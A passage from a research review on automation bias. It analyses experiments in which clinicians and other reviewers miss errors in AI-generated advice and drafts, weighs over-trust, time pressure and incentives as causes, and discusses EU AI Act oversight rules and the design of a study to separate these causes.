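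For 24 people, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus began to shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. For another 28, the disease was life-threatening, and a £4.50 bonus began to shrink below 90%. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

The high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis with the AI, as the cost-benefit account predicts, but accepted more of its wrong diagnoses. When the AI contradicted a diagnosis that participants had got right on their own, the typical person kept the right diagnosis in 42% of cases in the low-stakes group and 33% in the high-stakes group (p = 0.054).

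All of this evidence is weak. The difference in overreliance was barely significant. Johnson also reports the difference in time as significant, but with groups this small, an effect of the reported size (0.44 standard deviations) would normally give a p-value of about 0.12. The high-stakes group faced a larger bonus, a stricter target and a more frightening disease, so any of these could have caused the differences.

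Over-trust does not explain the result well, since both groups gave the AI the same median trust score afterwards. Johnson suggests the pictures left people unsure of their own judgement, and that under pressure they let the AI share the responsibility. A doctor might similarly feel safer making a mistake that the software also made, which would give her a reason to follow the AI unrelated to its accuracy or her workload.

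Taking longer over a decision seems to have helped only when the stakes were low. In the low-stakes group, the odds of keeping a correct diagnosis were about three times as high when a decision took one standard deviation longer. In the high-stakes group, the odds hardly changed with time. This fits better with deliberation having no effect than with Johnson's description of the group as deferring more the longer they deliberated.

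The cost-benefit account can explain part of this, since it predicts how much effort people will make, not whether the effort will succeed. The hotel-review participants who faced a fine for wrong answers also took longer without becoming more accurate. But if the extra time merely failed to help, the high-stakes group should have done as well as the other group, and it did worse. If the high-stakes group really did defer more to the AI, the account needs to include another factor, such as the wish to share blame.

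### Enough time, accurate beliefs and no reason to check

Lack of incentive is a third possible cause of missed errors, besides over-trust and lack of time. Suppose a reviewer knows that one draft in ten is wrong and has a free afternoon, but nobody will ever trace a missed error back to her. Giving her more time or telling her the error rate would change nothing, because she already has spare time and knows the rate.

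An experimenter could therefore easily misdiagnose this reviewer. One who only gave her more time could blame over-trust when she still missed errors, and one who only told her the error rate could blame lack of time.

Incentive and time are hard to separate. Under the checking formula, a reviewer who loses little from a missed error can stop checking as early as one who is short of time. For the maze participants, low pay and scarce time were almost the same thing, because they could have been earning money elsewhere instead of working on a maze for a fraction of a cent.

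The effort of checking is partly a matter of time, because a laborious check makes each error take longer to find. But checking can still be tedious when the reviewer has plenty of time. Correcting takes separate effort, which the reviewer makes only after she suspects an error. If a participant noticed a wrong emissions figure but left it because she would have had to type another one, she had neither over-trusted the AI nor run out of time to look.

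Incentives cannot replace trust as the explanation for every result. Low stakes may explain why so many of the medical students did not check at all, but not why they checked less when the alerts were wrong, because the stakes were the same throughout.

People who work online for small payments may also respond to money more than professionals do. A doctor can lose far more than 50 cents by missing an error, and most doctors care about their patients even when no one is watching. But the patient bears most of the harm, and the doctor may never hear of it. To measure the effect of expecting to hear about missed errors, an experimenter could give doctors the same drafts, stated error rate and protected time, but tell only some of them that a colleague would show them every error they had missed.

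## Clinicians reviewing AI drafts without a set time limit

Reviewing a language model's diagnosis, with reasons for and against it, is closer to everyday review than tasks involving a maze or a table of emissions. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025, with advice available from ChatGPT-4o. They had 75 minutes in total, an average of 12.5 minutes per case, with no limit on any single case.

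All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. Half received error-free recommendations from ChatGPT. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Physicians could ignore the advice and use their usual reference sources instead. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the errors do not seem to have discouraged them from using it.

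| | Right advice on all six cases | Wrong advice on three of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 points for reasoning and 18.3 points for the first-choice diagnosis. These gaps are averaged over all six cases, but only three included wrong advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in correct diagnoses corresponds to 28.8 points on the cases with errors. Physicians would have misdiagnosed about 38% of those cases, compared with 9.5% when the advice was right. Those who never consulted ChatGPT could not have been misled by it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

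Both groups had AI advice, so the gap between them reflects both the harm of wrong advice and the loss of right advice. An earlier trial gives some idea of how much right advice helps. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors GPT-4 and others only conventional resources, with an hour for up to six cases. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, as *Augmentation or erosion?* reports.

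Doubling the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores, as before, gives 23 points on the cases with errors. If right advice raised scores by only 2 points in Pakistan too, wrong advice lowered them by the other 21. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests, based on other recent work, that training may make right advice more useful. If right advice raised the trained physicians' scores by 15 points, wrong advice lowered them by only 8. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how large each effect was.

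Over-trust alone also doesn't easily explain the 2024 result. Doctors who deferred to GPT-4 should have scored close to its 92%, unless they got worse answers from it than the researchers did. The doctors seem to have left much of its good advice unused.

### Why trained physicians followed wrong advice

After 20 hours of training, the physicians in Pakistan must have known that language models make mistakes, but they had no reason to expect that the researchers had put serious errors in half of the cases. A physician who thought ChatGPT was wrong in one case in ten would have greatly underestimated the errors in this study and counted as over-trusting the advice, even though her belief might be right about ChatGPT in general and serve her well at work.

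Lack of time alone cannot explain the gap between the groups, since both had 75 minutes, but it could still explain why wrong advice did so much damage. Physicians had 12.5 minutes per case to read it, form an opinion, consult ChatGPT, look up anything doubtful and write an answer. If most finished early, the limit made little difference, but if they were still writing when time ran out, they may have skipped checks they wanted to make. The trial's two outcomes, the reasoning score and the first-choice diagnosis, measure only the quality of answers, so they can't be used to determine which happened. Giving other groups 40 minutes or two hours for the same cases would show whether the time limit mattered.

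### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Studies of medical images have the same difficulty when they compare only right and wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists read breast images alongside an estimate of cancer risk from ChatGPT-4 Turbo. Each case had two versions, one with a correct estimate and one with a deliberately wrong estimate. The trainees chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of 150 readings with correct estimates and 67.3% of 150 with wrong ones. With wrong estimates, accuracy fell among trainees early in their residency but hardly changed among advanced trainees.

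In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described at the start, the drop was also larger among less experienced radiologists. They may trust the software more, but they may also gain more from correct suggestions, which would make the drop larger even if wrong suggestions harmed them no more than their experienced colleagues.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids that problem because the same readers worked with and without AI. Nine readers checked 20 scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are bulges in the artery wall. On some scans the AI marked a harmless feature, such as a normal widening where a small artery branches off. The table shows how often readers rated those scans unremarkable.

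| Readers' experience | Without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Without AI, the three groups did about equally well, so the 40-point drop among inexperienced readers came from the false alarms. But each group had only three readers, so one unusually suggestible person could account for much of the difference.

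The drop could have causes other than over-trust. An experienced reader may recognise a harmless widening at once, while a beginner needs longer to decide that a marked spot is safe, so the same amount of time would leave her with more doubt. She may also have raised her rating out of caution, because a missed aneurysm can kill a patient and a false alarm usually leads to another look. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to know how often the readers thought the AI's marks were wrong, and whether beginners with more time returned to their original ratings.

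### Telling physicians which advice to doubt

In a later trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

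A traffic light can improve people's work by saving them time as well as by correcting their beliefs, so this result is not clear evidence of over-trust. Suppose a physician knows that three of six recommendations are wrong and has 12 minutes to check them. If she needs 5 minutes on average to find an error, as in the earlier examples, spreading her time evenly gives her 2 minutes per case and a 33% chance of finding each error. If the lights correctly single out the three wrong recommendations, she can spend 4 minutes on each, and her chance rises to 55%. Her total time and her belief that half of the recommendations are wrong are the same in both cases.

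The lights could also have helped physicians who checked nothing. A physician might drop any recommendation with a red light, deferring to three other AI models instead of the first. That would raise her score as long as the other models were right.

The benchmark figure was a purer test of trust, but it described ChatGPT's usual answers, not a set in which researchers had put errors in half. A high figure could have made physicians less careful. Because the same physicians saw both kinds of cue, we cannot tell how much of the 7.6 points came from each. A trial that gave some physicians only the benchmark figure and others only the lights could separate the two effects.

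### What editing time leaves out

In hospitals, researchers usually measure how long clinicians spend editing drafts and how busy they feel. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 emergency departments in one American health system. Clinicians there could choose when to use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. They used it for 8.6% of 315,242 notes.

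The researchers compared each clinician's AI-drafted notes with the same clinician's other notes. Editing took about as long for both, with a median difference of 10 seconds, although clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each AI-drafted note. At 200 characters a minute, that is about three and a half minutes of typing. If clinicians saved that typing during the editing period, they must have spent the time on something else, perhaps reading the draft. But the editing time didn't include the time they spent composing their own notes before revising them, so they may have saved the typing then.

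The measure also missed some of the reading. Timing started when the doctor first typed or placed the cursor, and it left out periods of more than a minute without activity. Two minutes spent reading a draft before touching it would not count. The analysis also excluded notes with zero editing time as implausible. Some of these may have been drafts that a doctor signed unchanged, which are the most likely to contain errors that nobody looked for.

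Kashiouris and colleagues also asked clinicians about mental demand, time pressure and effort, using three questions from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The average score fell by 40.2 points on a 100-point scale after the software arrived. But only 25 of 329 clinicians answered beforehand and 15 afterwards, and the two groups were mostly different people.

A broader review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026), combined evidence from 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals. Software that drafts notes from conversations made health professionals feel less rushed and report less effort, but each of these results came from only two studies, and the participants were volunteers who had adopted the tools early. Results for AI that reads images or supports clinical decisions were mixed,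 and some studies found that workload rose.

None of the 21 studies used a validated instrument to measure automation bias, complacency or the burden of verifying AI output. This is partly because Gong and colleagues excluded studies of diagnostic accuracy alone, which ruled out many experiments with seeded errors. But they did look for measures of automation bias and verification in the workload studies, and found none.

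Without such measures, a fall in workload is hard to interpret. Clinicians may have had much less to write and so more attention for checking. Or they may have found the work easier because they stopped checking, as may have happened with the medical students who missed errors and reported less mental load. Hospitals would see less burnout and faster notes in both cases. Researchers could plant a few errors in the drafts and ask about workload at the same time, which would show whether the clinicians who felt less busy also caught fewer mistakes.

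Research on AI-drafted replies to patients has similar gaps. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of these drafts. In trials at working clinics, clinicians seldom used the drafts, nearly always edited those they did use, and did not consistently save time. Researchers often measured how much of the text clinicians changed, but this doesn't show whether they caught medical errors, because a friendlier greeting counts the same way as a corrected dose.

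Clinicians who rarely use the drafts do not necessarily distrust them either. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer records of 75 health professionals in New York, whose rate of use was 19.4%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, and those unwanted drafts gave people more to review. A tool meant to save time can therefore add to the time pressure on the clinicians who check its work.

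### Many statements in one draft

In the experiments that varied time or effort, the AI usually gave a single answer, such as a percentage of tumour cells or the exit from a maze. A draft contains many statements, and one can be dangerous while the rest are fine. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) asked seven oncologists to mark the errors in 50 documents that a language model had written to explain treatment recommendations to cancer patients. The oncologists found errors in 16% of 1,420 paragraphs, and 15 of the documents contained at least one error that could harm a patient.

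The oncologists generally thought the documents would take little effort to correct. The effort of correcting errors made a difference in the emissions experiment, but the oncologists expected little of it, so it may matter less here than the effort of finding the errors among five times as many sound paragraphs. Pakull and colleagues had also asked the oncologists to look for errors. A doctor who opens a draft to send it may read it differently, even with the same beliefs about the AI and just as much time.

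A hurried reviewer with many statements to check can also choose which ones to skip. If she checks the doses and skips the background explanations, she may miss more errors than an unhurried colleague but still catch the dangerous ones. An experiment that counted all missed errors equally would then exaggerate the harm from hurry. It would understate the harm if she corrected the wording first because bad phrasing is easy to see.

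Gong and colleagues suggest that errors in grammatically polished text can slip past a critical reader. Human review can work very well on rougher drafts. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces a wrong word that looks odd in its sentence, whereas a language model can state a wrong fact in a normal sentence.

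*For the record* points out that missing information is even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page. A doctor reviewing a consultation note may have only her memory to check it against. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, which adds up to an hour and a half for a doctor who sees 20 patients. If she leaves the notes until evening, she may have plenty of time for each one but no longer remember that the first patient mentioned chest pain. The pathologists' images, by contrast, would have looked the same at the end of the day.

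## What the experiments share, where they differ and which remedies follow

The table covers the experiments with people that varied time, workload, effort or incentives. It also includes Lijo's test of an AI reviewer, because Lijo gave the reviewer a false error rate without changing the drafts.

| Experiment | What varied | AI accuracy fixed? | No-AI control? | Trust varied or measured? | Result |
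|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, flight simulation | Other tasks or none | Yes, at each level of reliability | No | Varied indirectly, through reliability | Busy people missed more failures of a constant system |
| Lyell and colleagues, prescribing | Interruption, complexity | Yes | Yes | Neither | Wrong alerts did great harm with or without pressure |
| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | Ten-second countdown | Yes | Yes, always first | Neither | As many judgements overturned, more weight on the AI |
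| Swaroop and colleagues, alien patients | Timers | Yes | Yes | Neither | More faulty advice accepted when it came with the question |
| Haduong and Smith, hotel reviews | 30-second deadline, fine | Yes | First answers only | Measured afterwards | Hurried people used explained advice less well |
| Snyder and colleagues, jokes | Speed of arrivals | Yes, at two levels | Yes | Varied indirectly, through quality | Busy people followed advice more |
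| Zhi and colleagues, essays | 10 or 30 minutes | No, live chatbot | Yes | Not varied | Early access improved only hurried essays |
| Beck and colleagues, emissions | Typing in corrections | Yes | No | Attitudes measured, first impressions varied | Fewer suggestions rejected, both right and wrong |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | Pay, ease of checking | Yes | No | Not varied | Fewer wrong exits accepted at higher pay |
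| Holstein and colleagues, images | Pay for working alone | Yes | No | Not varied | Less acceptance, no clear gain in accuracy |
| Johnson, bone disease | Stakes | Yes | Yes, always first | Measured afterwards | More time taken, more wrong advice accepted |
| Lijo, AI reviewer | Stated error rate | Yes | No | Varied directly | Less checking, more errors sent out |

No experiment with people both varied the pressure and told participants different things about the same AI's error rate. Parasuraman and colleagues and Snyder and colleagues came closest, but they varied the machine itself. That also changes how much checking the machine warrants, so their results are weaker evidence about trust than results from varying only what participants were told.

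### Why the results disagree

The experiments created different kinds of pressure. The pathologists' countdown made proper checking impossible, the medical students' interruption left them as much time as before, and the call signs gave the air traffic participants a reason to slow down. Researchers call all three pressure or workload, but the three need not affect reliance in the same way.

The tasks also differed in whether reviewers could find the mistake by looking longer. They could in the mazes and the alien cases, but not in the hotel reviews. More time also would not help a reviewer who did not know the rule that an emissions figure broke.

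Most participants were students or online workers who were new to the task. Expertise can change how quickly reviewers find errors and how good their own judgement is, and both affect how much they should rely on the AI. Professionals may also have formed an opinion of a tool over months of use, whereas students have only the experimenter's description. None of these experiments compared enough beginners and experts, with and without time pressure, to show whether expertise helps reviewers who are short of time.

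Some disagreements arise because researchers measured different outcomes. The pathologists' answers showed no effect of the timer on the number of overturned judgements, but a modest effect on how far the advice moved their estimates. Time pressure can therefore increase people's reliance on advice without increasing their automation bias.

### More time, fewer cases and fewer tasks

The evidence for relieving pressure is strongest in tasks where people can see the information they need, such as the flight simulation and the alien cases. Swaroop and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with more time made predictions closer to their own knowledge and less anchored to the AI's answer.

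It is only a prediction that more time would help professionals who review written drafts, and they may keep hurrying out of habit after the time pressure ends. A hospital that gives its doctors more time should therefore track whether they open more patient records, as well as whether they miss fewer errors.

None of these experiments tested whether a shorter queue helps reviewers catch seeded errors. Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts that it would, especially when reviewers are close to their limit. In the earlier example, cutting the load by 11%, from 5.4 to 4.8 drafts an hour, is enough to make drafts with a 10% risk of error worth checking.

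Swaroop and colleagues tested the remedy of asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice under time pressure. People who answered first accepted faulty advice less often than those who saw it with the question (p = 0.04), but they also worked more slowly. Multiplying the number of aliens each group could treat in a 20-minute shift by its average score gives about 17 points for those who answered first and 22 for the others, so the remedy reduced the total amount of good work by about a quarter. It makes sense where a wrong answer does much more harm than a delayed one.

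### Accurate error rates

A reviewer who trusts the AI too much should check more when she learns how often it is wrong. Lijo confirmed this for an AI reviewer, but the evidence for people is indirect, and one older experiment suggests that many missed errors have a different cause. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft on target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events needing a response but failed to announce 6 of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.18.

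These students did not over-trust the aid on average. They estimated afterwards that it had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, so telling them the true figure would have raised their opinion of it. Lack of time cannot fully explain their misses either, because students without the aid had the same joystick task and caught nearly everything.

Rationing of attention fits better. A student has to notice all 100 events herself without the aid but only six with it, so the aid makes scanning the gauges about a seventeenth as useful to her. Even if she believes that the aid misses 19 events in 100, scanning is less than a fifth as useful as it would be without the aid. But students with the aid did not steer significantly better, which counts against this account, because any attention they saved did not visibly improve the other task.

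Differences in belief between individuals still seem to have mattered in Skitka's experiment. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions obeyed fewer of them (correlation −0.44). In the discussion section, Skitka reverses this result and describes the students who found the aid most reliable as making the fewest errors. The students' beliefs could also be a result rather than a cause, because a student who notices a wrong instruction will both disobey it and count it in her estimate.

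An organisation that wants to state an error rate must first measure it. Lijo points out that if auditors check k drafts and find no errors, they can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/k). After 60 clean drafts, that limit is 4.9%. A hospital would need to check about 300 drafts without finding an error before it could tell its doctors that the tool errs at most once in a hundred drafts.

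Overstating the rate does less harm than understating it, at least for reviewers whose time is not scarce. With the figures used earlier for Lijo's formula, a reviewer who believes a rate four times too high loses about 3 minutes per draft, compared with about 8 minutes for a rate four times too low.

### Warnings and practice with failures

Many organisations warn reviewers about automation bias in general terms. Skitka tested such a warning on 48 individuals and 48 pairs. They did the flight task with an aid that made six omissions and gave six wrong instructions. Some were told only that they could verify the aid's instructions, others that they must, and a third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

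| Training | Commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, and learned about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Explaining the errors reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 to 2.59 but had no significant effect on omission errors. A recalculation from the published averages and spreads, assuming 32 crews in each group, gives a 95% range of about 0.4 to 2.1 for that reduction. It is less certain that the explanation added anything to the order to verify, because the difference between 3.31 with the order alone and 2.59 with the explanation could be chance. Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction nor adding a second crew member, who also had multiplication problems to solve, made a significant difference.

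*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-informed crews obeyed more than two of every six wrong instructions. The results do not support the claim that training is useless.

Experiencing failures may change behaviour more than hearing about them. In a process-control experiment with 24 people, an automated aid recommended how to diagnose and handle faults, and the researchers recorded how much information each person looked up to verify its advice. People who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked significantly more, although this did not eliminate complacency. Those who followed false advice tended to have checked least.

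The benefit may not carry over from one kind of failure to another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained another 24 people on a system that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing missed alarms led people to monitor the alarms better and make fewer omission errors, but not to check the diagnoses more or make fewer commission errors. Similarly, a doctor who practises only on drafts with false statements may learn to check what is written but not to look for missing warnings, so her practice cases should include both kinds of error.

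Training people with failures can work by correcting their beliefs, but it also teaches them how to check, which makes each check faster. The experiments do not separate these effects. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. They report that failures had stronger effects than good experience, which suggests that a few realistic mistakes could counteract the effect of many sound drafts.

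These training experiments tested the remedies under some pressure, because all the participants had several tasks at once. The researchers did not give the same training to people with lighter workloads, so we do not know how much of its benefit is lost under pressure.

### Pay and accountability

Reviewers who have time and know the error rate may still need a reason to check. Pay can motivate them, as it did in the maze tasks, but it can't give them more skill or time.

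Accountability, or expecting to have to justify one's work to somebody, is closer to what hospitals and companies already use. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The effect probably depends on what people must justify. A doctor who must explain every late reply, rather than every missed error, has more reason not to open the patient's record.

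In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did better. Pilots already answer for passengers' lives, so an experimenter's demand may add little to the accountability they feel. The study does not show that feeling accountable caused the better results, because careful people may both feel more responsible and check more.

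*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment in which 52 students looked for enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more errors than those with the 80% aid, but the difference disappeared when they were held accountable. We would expect this result if accountability made people check a poor aid more carefully, but four groups of about 13 students are too small to settle the question.

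Accountability could also backfire. Under the checking formula, it makes a hurried reviewer spend longer on each draft, even when the people waiting lose more from the delay than she gains from the extra checking. It may also make her more likely to agree with the AI, if she expects more sympathy for a mistake that the software made too. Johnson suspected this of the participants who faced high stakes. Telling reviewers that agreement with the AI is no excuse might prevent this, but none of these experiments tested it.

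### Awareness and support in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses misplaced trust more directly than lack of time. Article 14 concerns the design of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in recruitment, credit decisions and medical devices. The companies that supply these systems must enable the people who oversee them to stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and to disregard or override its output.

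Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article does not mention time or caseload. "Support" could include both, but the article also preserves a deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. An employer could argue that it complies by giving reviewers a course and a helpdesk, even if they have only 20 seconds for each decision.

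Skitka's results suggest that awareness alone would reduce some commission errors but leave omission errors largely unchanged. A provider could do more under current law. Because deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, the provider could test how many outputs one person can review in an hour and include that limit in the instructions. It could also state measured error rates, which would give overseers more to act on than a general warning.

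Article 14 requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. There are some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Skitka's pairs got no measurable benefit from a second person, but they shared one screen and divided the work. Separate verification might work better because neither person can leave the check to the other.

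Neither article applies yet, because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

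The amendment also weakened a general duty on training. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. Deployers of high-risk systems must still ensure that overseers are competent. The Act therefore has separate provisions for what overseers know and for the support they get, but only the provisions on knowledge are detailed.

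### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive experiment would vary whether people have AI output, whether they have ample or short time, and whether they are told the AI's true error rate or a lower one. Only people with AI output would be told an error rate, so there would be six groups instead of eight.

Suppose doctors each review 50 AI-drafted replies to patients, ten of which contain a planted error that can be found by checking the patient's record. The researchers tell half of the doctors that one draft in five is wrong and the other half that one in fifty is. Other doctors write replies to the same patients without AI, and the researchers score whether they make the same mistakes. The computer records which documents each doctor opens and for how long.

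The short time limit should be half the time that unhurried doctors take for the same kind of work, as measured beforehand. Writing a reply takes longer than reviewing one, so the same limit for everyone would put the writers under more pressure than the reviewers.

All the doctors with AI would try a few drafts and estimate how many in a hundred are wrong before they hear any figure. The false figure creates over-trust artificially to test its effects, so the estimates are needed to measure how much over-trust doctors already have. At the end, the doctors would give another estimate and learn about the false figure. To keep their reasons for checking equal, all of them would know from the start that a colleague will show them every error they missed.

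If over-trust causes most missed errors, doctors told the AI's true error rate should open more records and catch more errors than those told the lower rate. If lack of time is the main cause, ample time should help even doctors who know the true rate. The groups without AI would show how much of the improvement from ample time has nothing to do with AI. Doctors who have ample time and know the true rate may still miss errors. Those who never opened the record may have lacked a reason to check, and those who opened it may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the problem.

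The experiment would have to be large. Take the invented example from the start, in which error rates are 10% without AI and 30% with it when people have ample time, and 25% and 60% when they are hurried. The interaction is 15 percentage points. The number of decisions needed in each cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four cells] / 0.15²

where p is the error rate in a cell, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the interaction if it exists. The sum is 0.09 + 0.1875 + 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.7275, so n is about 254. With 120 independent decisions per cell, about as many as in each kind of case in the prescribing experiment, the chance of detecting the interaction would be only about 49%. Detecting one half as large would take roughly four times as many decisions as detecting this one.

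Only cases with planted errors count towards the 254. If one draft in five is wrong, each cell with AI needs about 1,270 drafts, and if one in twenty is wrong, about 5,080. This is one reason experimenters plant more errors than reviewers would meet at work.

The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent, as they would be if 254 different people in each cell made one decision each. Decisions by the same doctor are not independent, because a careless doctor is likely to miss several errors. Suppose lasting differences between doctors account for a tenth of the variation in misses, and each doctor meets ten planted errors in one condition. The required number of decisions per cell then grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to 483. That takes 49 doctors per cell, or 294 for six groups. With 100 planted errors per doctor, each cell would still need 28 doctors, and adding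 more errors could not reduce that number below 26.

Treating tasks done by the same worker as independent makes results look more certain than they are. In Lijo's simulation of 16 workers who did 15 tasks each, calculations that did this gave 95% ranges that contained the true value only 88% of the time.

If each doctor worked under all four conditions in the example, her general carelessness would affect every condition equally and cancel out of the interaction. About 229 decisions per condition would then be enough, provided that all doctors respond to AI and hurry in the same way. But the alien doctors kept working fast after their timers disappeared, and a doctor who has heard the true error rate will not believe a lower one afterwards. Each doctor should therefore have only one time limit and be told only one error rate, but she could handle some patients with AI and others without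 it.
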